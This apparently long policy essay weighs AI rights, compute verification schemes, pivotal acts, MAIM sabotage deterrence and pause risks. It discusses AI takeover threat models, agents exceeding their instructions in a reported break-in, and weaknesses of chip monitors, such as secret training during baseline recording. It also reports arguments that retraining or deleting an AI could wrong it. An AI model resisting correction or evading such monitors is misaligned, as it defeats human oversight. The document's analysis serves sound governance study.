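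One critic replies that burglars would also stop sneaking around if people handed over their money. Whatever the law allows, an AI might gain by secretly breaking it. For instance, an AI, which could not fall ill, might end up richer after starting a pandemic. Barnett answers that people with very different goals usually cooperate under good institutions, and that few AI systems would want to break the law for its own sake. But the AI in the pandemic example would break the law for gain if it had a good enough chance of escaping detection, so AI systems would still need to be monitored even if they had legal freedom.

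Barnett also argues on ethical grounds that it is arbitrary to put human preferences above those of an AI with an equally sophisticated mind. If he is right, people could wrong an AI by deleting it or changing its goals against its will. On Pettit's view of liberty, an owner might dominate an AI merely by having the power to delete it.

All this assumes that an AI can have interests that matter morally. Philosophers disagree about whether this requires consciousness, the ability to feel pain, or only goals. Salib and Goldstein avoid the question by basing their case on how AI systems behave. They add that if AI systems do have welfare, property and contract rights may protect it better than a rule against cruelty, because the systems could choose what to pursue.

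If people can wrong an AI, a measure that spares human liberty may still be unjustly coercive. Constant monitoring and forced retraining of a model would be examples. Another might be Salib and Goldstein's refusal to let AI systems reproduce or have privacy, since denying humans these things would be a grave injustice. Salib and Goldstein reply that AI may not value such things. An international halt would avoid wronging any AI system it kept from being built, but it would coerce people instead.

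### Could a far more capable system defeat both?

A much more capable AI could find software flaws faster than anyone could repair them, or attack power, communications and hospitals at once. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that society has already adjusted to fuzzers, which were superhuman at finding such flaws. But a person decides what to do with the flaws a fuzzer finds, whereas an AI attempting a takeover could choose its own targets, hide its work and change plans when something failed. The history of fuzzers is therefore weak evidence about whether society could resist such an AI.

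Their 2026 essay focuses on people who misuse AI and does not discuss agents that exceed their instructions, like those that broke into Hugging Face. Narayanan's slides describe society as "on track" to deal with catastrophic risks, but in the essay they call the US government's resilience efforts underwhelming. They still assume that defences can keep pace with AI.

Resilience may be worth having even if its proponents are wrong about AI. *AI is Not Normal Technology* argues that AI's effects may be gradual only at first, but that the proponents' policy conclusions may still be correct. If AI is unusually dangerous, the West can't safely slow its defences while its adversaries improve their attacks. This is a reason to invest in resilience, but not to rely on it alone.

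Salib and Goldstein accept that rights would be useless against an AI that could defeat humanity with little loss and had nothing to gain from trade. "We are dead either way," they write. But they think an AI would have to be extremely powerful for this to be true. A lawyer who charges $1,000 an hour could do her own tax return in half an hour, but she would lose $500 of work, so she pays an accountant $300. In the same way, an AI that was short of computer chips might pay people to maintain its servers, even if it could do the job better itself. Trade would no longer protect people if the AI were short of energy, which they also need, because it would gain more by seizing the power supply and letting them starve.

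The peace could also last while becoming steadily worse for people. In one of their examples, a war would destroy 20 per cent of all resources, and each side has an even chance of winning the rest. Each can expect 40 per cent from fighting, so both prefer a peace that gives them more than that. If the AI had a 95 per cent chance of winning, it could expect 76 per cent of the resources from fighting, and humans only 4 per cent. Both would still prefer peace, but humans might have to accept little more than 4 per cent, which would be close to gradual disempowerment.

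The final version of *AI Rights for Human Safety* appeared in June 2026, a month before the Hugging Face break-in. It mentions Mythos, a model that Anthropic considered too dangerous to release publicly that April, but still classes present systems as too weak for a real contest with humanity, using GPT-4, a model from 2023, as its example. Salib and Goldstein now claim less for rights than they did in the abstract of an earlier version, where they wrote that rights could "avoid conflict". They now say that rights could help to reduce the risk and are "not a panacea". Buterin's post and Barnett's proposal predate the incidents of 2026.

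Rapid AI progress could also undermine the bargain. If everyone could see that an AI would be unbeatable in two years, humans would have a reason to attack while they could still win, and the AI would have a reason to strike first. Salib and Goldstein's limits on self-improvement might delay the point at which an AI becomes unbeatable, but a company could bring it closer by building a stronger successor. They therefore also want humans to improve their defences. Even an unreliable way to shut down a dangerous AI would make an attack riskier for it. They also suggest a system that would cripple the production of advanced chips if an AI attacked, so the bargain would depend partly on a threat of destruction as well as on resilience.

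## How intrusive enforcement would have to be

Buterin's reserve pause would require officials to find the large chip clusters. MIRI's halt would also require them to know what the chips are doing. If inspectors can find that out by watching a limited number of data centres, most people will never deal with an inspector. If they can't, enforcement has to reach small laboratories, researchers and perhaps home computers, and the objection that it would lead to tyranny becomes much harder to answer.

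### Chips and uranium

Supporters of compute controls often compare AI chips to uranium. In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), Yonadav Shavit points out that the same centrifuges can enrich uranium for a power station or for a bomb, with the bomb requiring only a longer run and a different arrangement of the machines. Governments responded with the Non-Proliferation Treaty and inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). By Shavit's count, nine countries have nuclear weapons, while 33 have nuclear power. Similarly, the same chips in a data centre can train a harmless model or a dangerous one.

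Chips also come from few places. In 2023 Shavit counted fewer than two dozen plants worldwide that could make chips advanced enough for efficient AI training. Scher and colleagues add that the chips are expensive and specialised, and that frontier training takes thousands of them. Five very large cloud companies own over two-thirds of the world's AI compute, according to an April 2026 entry in *Our latest work*, a list of findings from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI trends. Inspectors could cover most of the hardware by starting with those five companies.

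Critics reply that uranium has few uses besides bombs and electricity. Once inspectors know that the uranium went into a reactor and stayed there, they don't have to ask what people do with the electricity. AI chips, like electricity, have many uses, so inspectors also have to look into what customers do with them.

How intrusive enforcement has to be depends on the rule. To enforce a ban on very large training runs, an inspector needs to know whether a developer used thousands of chips for weeks to train one model. To enforce a rule about what a model may know, or what customers may ask it, she needs to examine the model's contents or the customers' queries. The critics' objection that enforcement would be too intrusive is much stronger against the second kind of rule.

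The comparison has two other weak points. Shavit concedes that a model trained in breach of the rules could spread undetectably and run on consumer hardware, whereas nobody can duplicate a bomb by copying a file. The amount of hardware is also growing quickly. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, estimates that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter is growing 2.5 times a year.

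But better monitoring could make the rules themselves less restrictive. When the United States barred the sale of advanced chips to China in October 2022, it cut off harmless users along with the military, partly because it had no way to tell them apart. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) suggests that checks on how buyers use exported chips could replace some of these blanket bans, and a buyer such as a Chinese hospital might prefer inspections to getting no chips.

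### Shavit's proposal for a private check

Shavit wanted inspectors to learn whether a company had broken a training rule without seeing its data or models. Governments would first keep a register of who owns each chip, beginning at the factory. Built-in software would interrupt the chip at random moments to save a copy of the part of the model the chip was working on.

The owner would keep that copy, and the inspector would get only a hash, which is a short string of characters calculated from a file. Nobody can work out the file from the hash, but any change to the file produces a different hash. The owner would also store a full record of each training run, including the data and settings, and give the inspector hashes of that record.

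Inspectors would then choose chips at random, check their serial numbers and look for signs of tampering. For each hash they found, the owner would have to produce the original data that matched it, inside a small computer cluster that both sides trusted, with no outside connection. Programs there would repeat short stretches of the training to test whether the record was genuine, then check whether the run had broken a rule. The inspectors would see the verdict and know how many chips the company had.

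This check would miss a good deal. By 2023, companies had already bought hundreds of thousands of chips, many of which lacked the necessary security features. Chips also run other large computations, such as climate models, and Shavit had no straightforward way to distinguish these from AI training, so some chips would have to be exempt. The check would also miss small training runs, and it might miss a company that forged its training records, because nobody had a reliable test for forgeries.

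His figures also show how the burden of inspection grows as the limit on training falls. He assumes 10 million chips worldwide, each three times as fast as an Nvidia H100. To have a 90 per cent chance of catching a 10^25 FLOP run within a month of its end, inspectors would need to examine about 232,000 chips a year. That would take roughly 232 inspectors, fewer than the 280 the IAEA had in 2021.

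The number of inspectors needed is inversely proportional to the size of the training run. At 10^24 FLOP, the threshold for the ban in MIRI's draft, the same formula gives about 2,300 inspectors. At 10^22 FLOP, where the draft's reporting requirement begins, two of these chips could finish the run in under three weeks. Inspectors would then have to examine most of the world's AI chips every month, so random sampling would barely reduce their work.

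### Verification work since then

Later designs rely less on the chip's own software, which a government with unlimited access to the chip could probably defeat. Baker and colleagues describe six layers of checks. One uses security features inside the chips. Two use devices outside them, either network taps that copy passing data or sensors that measure things like power use. The other three are whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and espionage. Each layer could in principle verify an agreement on its own. The paper deals only with projects that use thousands of chips for several months, partly to leave smaller users alone.

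The layers that rely on people could start soonest. Baker and colleagues expect that cheats could evade the technical layers until researchers make substantial progress. They also warn that verification could leak secrets, hinder innovation and centralise power. If a device can switch chips off as well as monitor them, they suggest that several parties should have to approve its use.

Until verification technology is ready, inspectors can compensate with more access to data centres. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, say that inspectors could immediately start visiting data centres, counting the chips and installing cameras. Chips that reported their own location would make these visits unnecessary and might reveal only the general area, but they would need better protection against tampering. Scher and Thiergart also think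 that inspectors might have to monitor fairly small data centres, because several sites with about 5,000 chips each could train a large model together.

A halt that began tomorrow would be more intrusive than one that began after a few years of engineering work on verification. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) estimates that a serious effort could make rules for data centres verifiable within a few years. But MIRI's researchers have a reason not to wait, because they fear that delay will let AI chips spread.

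Some of the engineering already exists. *AI Verification* (Harack, April 2026) describes a demonstration by the non-profit OpenMined, the UK AI Security Institute and Anthropic. The participants could all inspect a program and then run it on private data from more than one organisation, without showing each other the data. Harack thinks this method is good enough for commercial models, but would not trust it to withstand a determined attack by the United States or China, the two countries that would have to rely on it under MIRI's draft.

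Cankaya's *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, MIRI's own working paper on the subject, starts from that harder case. It follows a single request through a system that rival governments might accept. Suppose a journalist asks an AI service to summarise a leaked document.

1. The request enters the data centre through a cable with a network tap on it. The tap turns all the traffic into hashes without interpreting any of it.
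2. The hashes go to the foreign inspectors and to the data centre's owner. The owner keeps the traffic itself, including the document and the summary, and writes a list of what each stretch of traffic contains.
3. Later, perhaps months later, the inspectors pick some hashes at random. If they pick the journalist's, the owner has to put her original request into a sealed system inside the data centre.
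4. Each side has its own trusted computer there. Both computers check the request against the hashes, then run it again to see whether the declared model really gives that answer.
5. Software screens the result against the agreed rules, for example whether the model was on an approved list and whether the use was a forbidden one.
6. If the two computers agree, the inspectors receive a short verdict. By default it identifies only the hashes they had asked about.

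No foreign official reads the journalist's document, but the owner has to keep it for as long as inspectors may ask for it, and during that time it may be stolen or obtained through a court order. Software also scans the document to check whether her request was allowed.

Cankaya considers total computing power too crude a measure. He wants to record enough to identify every individual computation, so that inspectors could in principle check compliance with any rule, and new rules would need only new software. The critics of compute control fear this flexibility, because a ban on covert propaganda could grow into a ban on opposition leaflets with no change to the equipment. In an international agreement, two rival governments would both have to approve the software, but a government that installed the same equipment for its own purposes would not need a rival's approval. The system protects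 people's privacy against inspectors, but on Pettit's view whoever writes the rules could still dominate its users.

The tap also monitors only what crosses the cable. According to *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026), which describes such a device, it directly prevents an owner from smuggling out the results of secret work, but not from doing the work. Detecting that work requires other sensors.

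Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, tested whether forbidden training can be detected from the electrical current a chip draws. He clamped a probe to the power supply of a single Nvidia H200 chip and recorded 23.4 hours of current. A program trained to recognise permitted work had to flag anything else. It flagged at least 99.9 per cent of the five-second stretches that contained forbidden training, including training he had disguised in five different ways. When run continuously, it caught all 188 hidden bursts of training, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work.

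This is a good result for a device that records no one's data, but the test involved one chip and a model over a thousand times smaller than the leading ones. One false alarm is not enough to establish a rate, but if every chip in a 100,000-chip data centre raised one every 8.8 hours, inspectors would face more than 11,000 false alarms an hour. Cankaya expects unexplained alarms to lead to further disclosure, so an unreliable sensor would expose more private data.

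The check can also fail without anyone noticing. If the owner secretly trains a model while inspectors record what permitted work looks like, the monitor may later treat training as permitted. Inspectors would therefore need close control of the machines during this initial period before they could leave them alone.

Other groups are working on similar tools. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (2026) describes a method that uses readings from the chips themselves and is meant to give regulators "minimally invasive options". The engineering firm Amodo, which hosted Kimpson's chip, says in *AI Verification is needed for the US & China* that it is building a pilot system to re-run declared work. The critics' claim that no technical method can find dangerous work while keeping the rest private now looks too strong when the question is only whether a known chip is training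 a model, but it still holds for finding dangerous uses. No one has shown that any of these tools would stop a great power from cheating.

### The falling cost of training

All these checks assume that dangerous training needs a lot of chips, which becomes less true every year as methods and data improve.

MIRI's draft assumes a threefold fall each year. At that rate, a hundredfold fall, such as from 10^24 FLOP to 10^22, takes about 4.2 years (log 100 / log 3).

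The rate is uncertain. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) cites an estimate that the amount halved every 8.4 months between 2012 and 2023, which is a fall of about 2.7-fold a year, with a plausible range of 1.8 to 6.4. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a range of two- to sixfold a year. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) has a central estimate of sixfold, and Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* suggests that tenfold or more is possible.

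The highest figure is in MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*. That figure is based only on the models that reached each level of capability with the least compute so far, and it depends on the weight chosen for each level, so it is better read as a warning than as a forecast.

The 16 H100s that MIRI's draft would leave unmonitored can do 10^22 FLOP of training in about a week, and so 10^23 in about ten weeks.

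| Yearly fall in compute needed | Time until a 10^24 FLOP capability takes 16 H100s ten weeks | Time until it takes them one week |
|---|---|---|
| Twofold | 3.3 years | 6.6 years |
| Threefold | 2.1 years | 4.2 years |
| Sixfold | 1.3 years | 2.6 years |
| Sixtyfold | 7 months | 1.1 years |

A fixed limit therefore becomes looser with time. Miotti (2023), in *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, proposed banning runs above 10^24 FLOP and reviewing the limit at a yearly meeting, because he expected it would have to come down. MIRI's draft, published two years later, set the same limit. If training efficiency triples each year, a run of that size in late 2026 could match one that would have taken 2.7 × 10^25 FLOP in 2023, well above the level at which the EU presumes systemic risk.

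Governments could keep lowering the limit, but each reduction would subject smaller owners to inspection. *The Closing Window* (2026) says that limits on compute would probably become infeasible if a single consumer chip could train a catastrophically dangerous model. Governments would then have to monitor home computers or give up on the limits. Shavit calls policing people's own computers "highly unacceptable on ethical grounds", and MIRI's draft restricts research to avoid having to do this.

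Some evidence suggests that the fall will slow before it reaches home computers. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) finds that many improvements help large training runs far more than small ones. One estimate puts the efficiency gain over a decade at 22,000-fold, but it may have been only 20-fold for runs of about 10^16 FLOP. This is reassuring about very small runs, but it is weaker evidence about runs of 10^22 FLOP, which are a million times larger.

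### How much a research ban could achieve

A research ban has to slow the fall a great deal if a halt is to last for decades. For the hundredfold fall to take 30 years instead of 4.2, the ban would have to prevent about 86 per cent of the progress, measured on a logarithmic scale, or 91 per cent if the rate without a ban is sixfold a year. Halving the rate of progress would only double the time, to about eight years, or five at the sixfold rate.

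Limits on computing power alone would not achieve this. In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, Peter Barnett (2025) examined 36 improvements that went into two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. He estimates that researchers could still have developed half of them under a cap of eight H100 chips, or of the computing power used to train GPT-2, a model from 2019. Barnett also co-wrote MIRI's draft, and his result helps explain why it goes beyond chips, since a ban has to reach people who need only a small cluster to develop their ideas.

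It might still work better than one would expect from these numbers, because progress is uneven. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* attributes 72 per cent of the gains it measured (again on a logarithmic scale) to a single change, the move to the transformer. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* explains that a method might double efficiency in a small run and multiply it a thousandfold in a very large one. Researchers who could run only small tests might find a method as important as the transformer and never learn how good it was. But if a single discovery matters that much, one leak could undo years of enforcement.

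Small models can also improve by learning from the output of larger ones, as *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) notes. Freezing development of the largest models would give small models less to learn from, but they could still learn from the existing large ones. According to the same paper, hardly anyone monitors AI research, and a government that tried would face political and practical difficulties. Nobody can say with much confidence whether a ban would stop 20 or 90 per cent of progress.

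### Research, code and model weights as speech

In the United States, a research ban would have to comply with the First Amendment's protection of free speech. A treaty would not remove that requirement, because in *Reid v. Covert* (1957) the Supreme Court rejected the idea that an international agreement can override constitutional rights.

Courts are especially suspicious of prior restraint, where the government stops a publication in advance instead of punishing it afterwards. In *United States v. Progressive* (1979), a judge took the rare step of blocking an article, which Howard Morland had written about the hydrogen bomb without access to classified documents. Judge Robert Warren thought publication could do the country grave, direct, immediate and irreparable harm, although he accepted that the article was probably not a do-it-yourself guide. He also relied on the Atomic Energy Act,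 which expressly allowed such orders. The government dropped the case after a Wisconsin newspaper printed similar information.

A paper on cheaper AI training would be harder to suppress under this test. Its harm would be years away and would depend on what other people did with it, and AI has no equivalent of the Atomic Energy Act. But Congress could pass one, and a judge who believed that human extinction was at stake might interpret "immediate" as loosely as Warren did.

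In *Bernstein v. Department of Justice*, Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student in mathematics, wanted to publish an encryption program, but the export rules of the time required a licence, as they did for weapons. A federal appeals court ruled in his favour in 1999. It reasoned that programmers use source code to express ideas to one another, so a system for licensing such expression must limit officials' discretion, produce quick decisions and allow prompt review by a court. MIRI's draft would do badly on this test, because an office would decide what research to ban and researchers would have no court to appeal to.

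The ruling is a weaker precedent than its fame suggests, because the court withdrew it to rehear the case and the government relaxed its rules before a new decision. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), another appeals court agreed that source code is protected speech but applied a milder test, because code also makes computers do things. Under that test, the government may regulate what code does if it has a substantial interest unrelated to suppressing ideas and restricts no more speech than it needs to. A limit on training runs would probably face no stricter test than this, since it would apply whatever the model outputs.

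Lawyers disagree about whether model weights, the numbers that training produces, are speech. Supporters of open models argue that publishing weights is publishing information, and that researchers study and modify them much as they do code. Opponents answer that *Bernstein* depended on people reading source code, whereas nobody reads billions of numbers to learn what their author thinks. If weights are not speech, a ban on releasing them would need only a rational connection to a legitimate purpose, which is very easy to show. If they are, the milder test from *Junger* seems most likely to apply.

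Courts have not settled whether model weights are protected speech. In 2025 a federal judge in Florida, at an early stage of a case against Character.AI, declined to hold that a chatbot's output was speech, but weights raise different legal questions from output. Under current law, a scientist's paper probably has more protection than the model it describes, which may be far more dangerous.

### Searches of data centres and homes

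The Fourth Amendment forbids unreasonable searches, and it protects businesses less than homes. In *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015), the Supreme Court struck down a rule that let police look at hotel guest registers on demand. A business must normally be able to ask a neutral decision-maker to review the demand before it faces a penalty for refusing.

Under *New York v. Burger* (1987), the government can inspect closely regulated industries without a warrant if it has a substantial interest, such inspections are necessary, and the law limits them clearly enough to take a warrant's place. In *Patel* the Court said it had recognised only four such industries, including firearms and mining. AI data centres might become another if Congress regulated them heavily first. Otherwise inspectors could get warrants, which the US law implementing the Chemical Weapons Convention already provides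 for when an owner refuses entry.

In *Illinois v. Caballes* (2005), the Supreme Court held that a drug dog's sniff around a car at a lawful traffic stop was not a search, because it could reveal only contraband. The government might make the same argument for a privacy-preserving check that reports only forbidden training. A data-centre owner could reply that the sniff did not require anyone to install equipment or keep years of customers' messages. Cankaya's system could also reveal much more than contraband, because its list of forbidden uses can be changed.

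Homes have far stronger protection. In *Kyllo v. United States* (2001), police pointed a heat sensor at a house to find the lamps of a cannabis grower, and the Supreme Court held that they needed a warrant. Using heat to look for a hidden chip cluster in a home would be much the same. The law on electricity meters is less clear. In 2018 a federal appeals court held that a city searched homes when it recorded their power use every 15 minutes, but it allowed the practice, partly because the city was not looking for crimes, as an AI inspector would be.

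Officials who wanted to track researchers' movements would face a similar obstacle. Under *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), police generally need a warrant to obtain a week or more of someone's phone-location records. These rules would make monitoring individuals slow and expensive, but inspections of large data centres could probably continue. The rules bind only American officials, so a Chinese researcher could not rely on them.

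### Right-to-compute laws

Some American legislators want to protect a right to compute. Montana became the first state to do so when its governor signed the Right to Compute Act in April 2025. The act protects private ownership and lawful use of computational resources, which it defines to include machine-learning systems as well as hardware. Any state restriction on these must be demonstrably necessary and narrowly tailored to a compelling government interest. That standard is close to strict scrutiny, the hardest test to meet in American constitutional law, and is much harder to meet than the one in *Junger*.

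The act remains in force in late 2026, and Montana's legislature next meets in regular session in January 2027. The American Legislative Exchange Council, a conservative group that drafts bills for state legislators, has published a model version of the act. In 2025, New Hampshire legislators proposed adding a similar right to the state constitution. An amendment there needs approval from three-fifths of each chamber and two-thirds of the voters.

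Preventing human extinction would surely count as a compelling interest. Montana would find it harder to show that a particular rule was necessary and narrow. A register of clusters with more than 10,000 chips might pass, but one that began at 17 chips would be more doubtful. The state would have to explain why a higher threshold would not be enough, and its answer would depend on disputed estimates of how fast training costs are falling.

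The act could not block a federal halt, because federal law overrides state law, but it might make one harder to enforce. Under *Printz v. United States* (1997), the federal government cannot order state officers to carry out its programmes, so Montana could refuse to help, and federal staff would have to find and inspect the chips themselves.

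## Whether the measures could cause the disaster they are meant to prevent

Intrusive enforcement might be worth the loss of liberty if it made AI takeover less likely, but some critics think certain measures would make takeover more likely or would start a war that did comparable harm. They raise this objection to plans to destroy rivals' chips, threats between governments, and pauses in AI development. Three philosophers extend it even to ordinary safety work.

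### Pivotal acts

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, argues in *AGI Ruin* (2022) that the world needs a pivotal act, a single drastic action that would stop everyone else from building dangerous AI. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means roughly AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. Because AI chips are everywhere and researchers keep publishing better methods, he expects that two years after the leading developer can destroy the world, five others will be able to as well. He argues that if all the powerful developers held back, they would only delay this, unless hardware and software progress stopped completely worldwide.

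Yudkowsky argues that building a system too weak to be dangerous does not help either, because it would not stop another laboratory, such as Facebook's, from destroying the world six months later. He concludes that the first group with a powerful AI it can trust must use it to stop the other groups while there are still few of them.

His usual example is "burn all GPUs", the chips that train and run AI. He says he does not advocate this, because tiny machines built to find and destroy every chip would have to work in a very complicated environment and so would be needlessly hard to align. He uses the example to show roughly how much power a real pivotal act would take, and calls it a mild overestimate. He also tests alignment proposals by asking whether they could make an AI that powerful safe. He thinks nothing an AI could do is both weak enough to be safe and strong enough to stop everyone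 else.

This is closer to a reason for despair than to the plan people often take it for, since Yudkowsky also thinks that nobody is on course to align such a system. He has said that even if someone aligned one, he could not see how a company would realistically get into a position to act. In 2022 he allowed one exception, a complete stop to progress in hardware and software, which is close to what his 2025 draft treaty would require.

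Others set a lower bar for what counts as pivotal. In an online discussion titled *Launch a nuclear weapon at every semiconductor fab on earth*, one participant doubts that the world would be better placed ten years after such an attack. Another replies that if AI would otherwise kill everyone within six months to two years, those ten years would give researchers 5 to 20 times as long to solve alignment.

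The AI researcher Andrew Critch thinks merely intending a pivotal act does harm. In *"Pivotal Act" Intentions* (2022), he agrees that AGI could cause human extinction and someone will eventually build an unsafe one if the world lets every project continue. But he denies that the first group to build a safe AGI must therefore attack the rest.

Suppose a laboratory plans to use its AI to hack its competitors and wipe their data. It has to hire people who will accept that plan. Such people tend to distrust outsiders, so other institutions stop working with the laboratory. As the laboratory grows, its staff begin to distrust colleagues who question the plan. If they ever get a powerful AI, they will feel pressure to use it before a competitor can stop them, perhaps before anyone has checked it properly. Critch adds in *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* (2022) that the chief executive would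 also have reason to worry, because employees willing to break into other companies for the greater good might steal the AI on a thumb drive and use it against him.

Rivals would probably learn of the plan, since staff change jobs. They would then fear for their property and even their physical safety, because an attack on their hardware might go wrong and hurt them. Each would have a stronger reason to finish first and spend less time on safety. This harm would begin years before anyone had an AI capable of the act, even if nobody ever carried it out.

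Critch does want somebody to be able to shut down an escaped AI. He supports developing devices that disable hardware with an electromagnetic pulse, but he doesn't want AI companies to plan or build them. He argues that before a company reaches AGI, it will probably develop other surprising capabilities, which it can show to influential outsiders who had not believed in them. Governments and other institutions can then regulate AI with much broader consent. He imagines an "AI immune system", in which several states and companies make the internet far more secure and install pulse devices in their own jurisdictions. He calls this a pivotal process and admits that it would be very difficult to coordinate.

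Yudkowsky replied beneath the second post that the proposal sounded less frightening only because it was vague. He asked how the "world global dictatorship" running the devices would monitor every computer, and what violence it would use against countries that refused. Another commenter asked what an American system would do about a suspected rogue AI in China. Software able to recognise a rogue AI would also have to be complicated and regularly updated, so a capable AI could probably hack it.

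The best defence of pivotal acts is that persuading governments may be harder than acting alone. A commenter on *"Pivotal Act" Intentions* calls the unilateral act "a far easier problem", even allowing for Critch's objections. Other defenders point out that a cautious step may leave people worse off even if it is unlikely to cause harm itself. Early in the Covid pandemic, for example, American regulators delayed new tests, which prevented harm from faulty ones but let the virus spread undetected.

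Events since 2022 partly support Critch. The Hugging Face break-in was the kind of surprising demonstration he had in mind, and a shutdown bill reached Congress within days. But the bill's apparent failure to cover such a break-in suggests that governments may react quickly and still not address the danger that prompted them to act. A team that acted alone would also face a political problem, even if its technology worked. Another commenter asks what the team would do after melting the chips, when every government regarded it as an enemy. The nearest government might arrest the team and take its AI. Someone who feared permanent tyranny would have little reason to prefer that outcome to a treaty.

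### Deterrence by sabotage

Governments could threaten each other's AI projects without having AGI. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the technology executive Alexandr Wang, describes a scheme called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. If the United States or China seemed about to gain an overwhelming advantage through AI, the other would sabotage that country's project. Because both would expect this, neither would try to gain such an advantage.

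The name MAIM echoes mutual assured destruction, the Cold War doctrine that neither superpower would launch nuclear weapons because the other would retaliate. But AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* points out that retaliation is not the main threat under MAIM. A nuclear power can wait until it detects an attack, while a government under MAIM has to act earlier, on a judgement about what its rival is about to build.

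The attacks would escalate in steps. A government might begin by secretly degrading a training run, then move to open cyberattacks, and bomb a data centre only if those failed. After that, it might attack targets that have nothing to do with AI. Hendrycks and his co-authors want both sides to make these steps clear in advance, build data centres far from cities and let each other see what happens inside them.

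Mutual deterrence might achieve much of what an international halt is for, without a treaty. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that in an ordinary race each side tries to slow its rival and speed itself up, whereas under mutual deterrence both slow down. Deterrence may also be what happens if nobody agrees on anything else. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) lists precedents including American and Israeli cyberattacks on Iran's nuclear programme and Allied sabotage of Nazi Germany's. The arrangement would be stable only if each side could see what the other was doing and disrupt it.

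MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) argues that neither condition is likely to hold. Hendrycks has suggested drawing the line that no state may cross at thousands of AI systems doing fully automated AI research. He thinks outsiders could detect this research and that it would take months to produce a superintelligence. MIRI replies that it might produce one much faster, and that companies will approach the line in small steps, none of which will look like a good reason to attack. Anthropic, for instance, has a trial delay before a new model is allowed to help build its successor, which suggests that models can already help. A foreign spy would struggle to tell when such help becomes full automation, since even developers cannot reliably predict what their next model will be able to do.

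Inspections would make it easier to tell when a rival has crossed the line, and *Superintelligence Strategy* suggests that a state could use the threat of sabotage to demand them. MIRI calls this circular, because the threat works only if the state can already tell when that has happened.

Sabotage may also do too little damage. Developers track a model's performance closely during training and can go back to an earlier copy if someone corrupts it. The Stuxnet worm, a cyberattack on Iran's nuclear programme, probably damaged about 11 per cent of the centrifuges it could have reached. In the war games that MIRI's analyst had seen, American and Chinese players regularly slowed each other's AI projects through sabotage but never stopped them. War games are weak evidence, as the analyst admits. But if sabotage only delays a project that might bring world dominance, a determined government will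 accept the delay, and its rival will be tempted to threaten something worse.

A misjudgement under the scheme could then start a war. Suppose Chinese intelligence learns that an American company has moved half its chips from customer service to thousands of AI agents that write code. The agents are writing accounting software, but from outside this looks like automated AI research, and Chinese officials think they may have only weeks to stop it. They secretly corrupt a training run. The company notices, goes back to an earlier copy of the model and improves its defences, so the next cyberattack fails. China must either let the project continue or fire missiles at the data centre. If it fires, the American government, which knows what the agents were doing, will see an unprovoked attack on its territory.

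*Against racing to AGI* favors deterrence over a race, but warns that better cybersecurity could leave missiles as the only deterrent, which would risk nuclear escalation. This is a problem because good cybersecurity also protects models from theft and makes it harder for an AI to escape.

Defenders of MAIM reply that states will behave this way whether or not anyone recommends it. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) say that no superpower would stand by while a rival turned a lead in AI into permanent dominance. Spies and military hackers already prepare to disrupt rival technology as part of their job. If so, clear lines and remote data centres would reduce an existing danger. This is a good argument for those precautions, but it is less convincing as a claim about the present because, as MIRI notes, nobody has yet observed threats or sabotage meant to stop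 AI progress, apart from export controls.

Three analysts at the research organisation RAND responded to the original paper in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (2025), objecting among other things that threats of sabotage are "unilateral and coercive". Hendrycks and Khoja answered in AI Frontiers that this mistakes self-defence for aggression, because pursuing dominance through superintelligence can count as an act of war. That may be true of a government that seeks dominance, but a government considering sabotage has to infer its rival's aim from computing activity that would look much the same if the rival wanted better medicines.

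MIRI criticises this approach, although its own draft agreement would let members bomb a project that broke the rules. It prefers limits that are easier to verify, such as caps on chip manufacture or on how much computing power a data centre may hold. Mistakes should be rarer, because an inspector can count chips more easily than she can judge whether research is fully automated. These limits would also apply earlier, which would reduce the risk of acting too late. But they would be more coercive towards everyone because they would forbid more harmless work, and a government enforcing them might bomb a site that posed no danger yet.

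Some analysts at RAND, including two of those three critics, want to lower the stakes. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, look for resilience that would deter AI-driven conflicts. If a country could withstand a rival's breakthrough, it would have less reason to strike first. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, combines resilience with mutual restraint and assurances. These ideas address the fear of a rival state better than the fear of AI takeover, because a country that felt safe from its rival's AI might still lose control of its own.

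### Pauses that backfire

Critics think a pause could also end badly, even though it involves no threat of missile strikes. One worry is that AI could advance suddenly when training resumes. During a pause, factories would keep making chips, and researchers would keep finding ways to train models with fewer of them. At the rates given earlier, the computing power of the chips sold would grow 2.5-fold a year, and training methods would become three times as efficient each year. After two years, a developer with the same share of new chips could train a model with the equivalent of about 56 times (2.5² × 3²) the computing power of its last one.

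Without a pause, developers would have reached the same level of capability at about the same time, but through several intermediate models, and people could have noticed new dangers in each. After the pause, people would face all of those dangers at once.

A government could avoid the jump by lifting the limit gradually. If each new model could use at most three times the effective computing power of the one before, developers would need four steps to cover the 56-fold gap. Limits on chips and research, like those in MIRI's draft, would also narrow the gap. The danger is greatest if a pause collapses. If China and the United States each thought the other was cheating, neither would wait for a gradual schedule, and both would have two years' worth of new chips.

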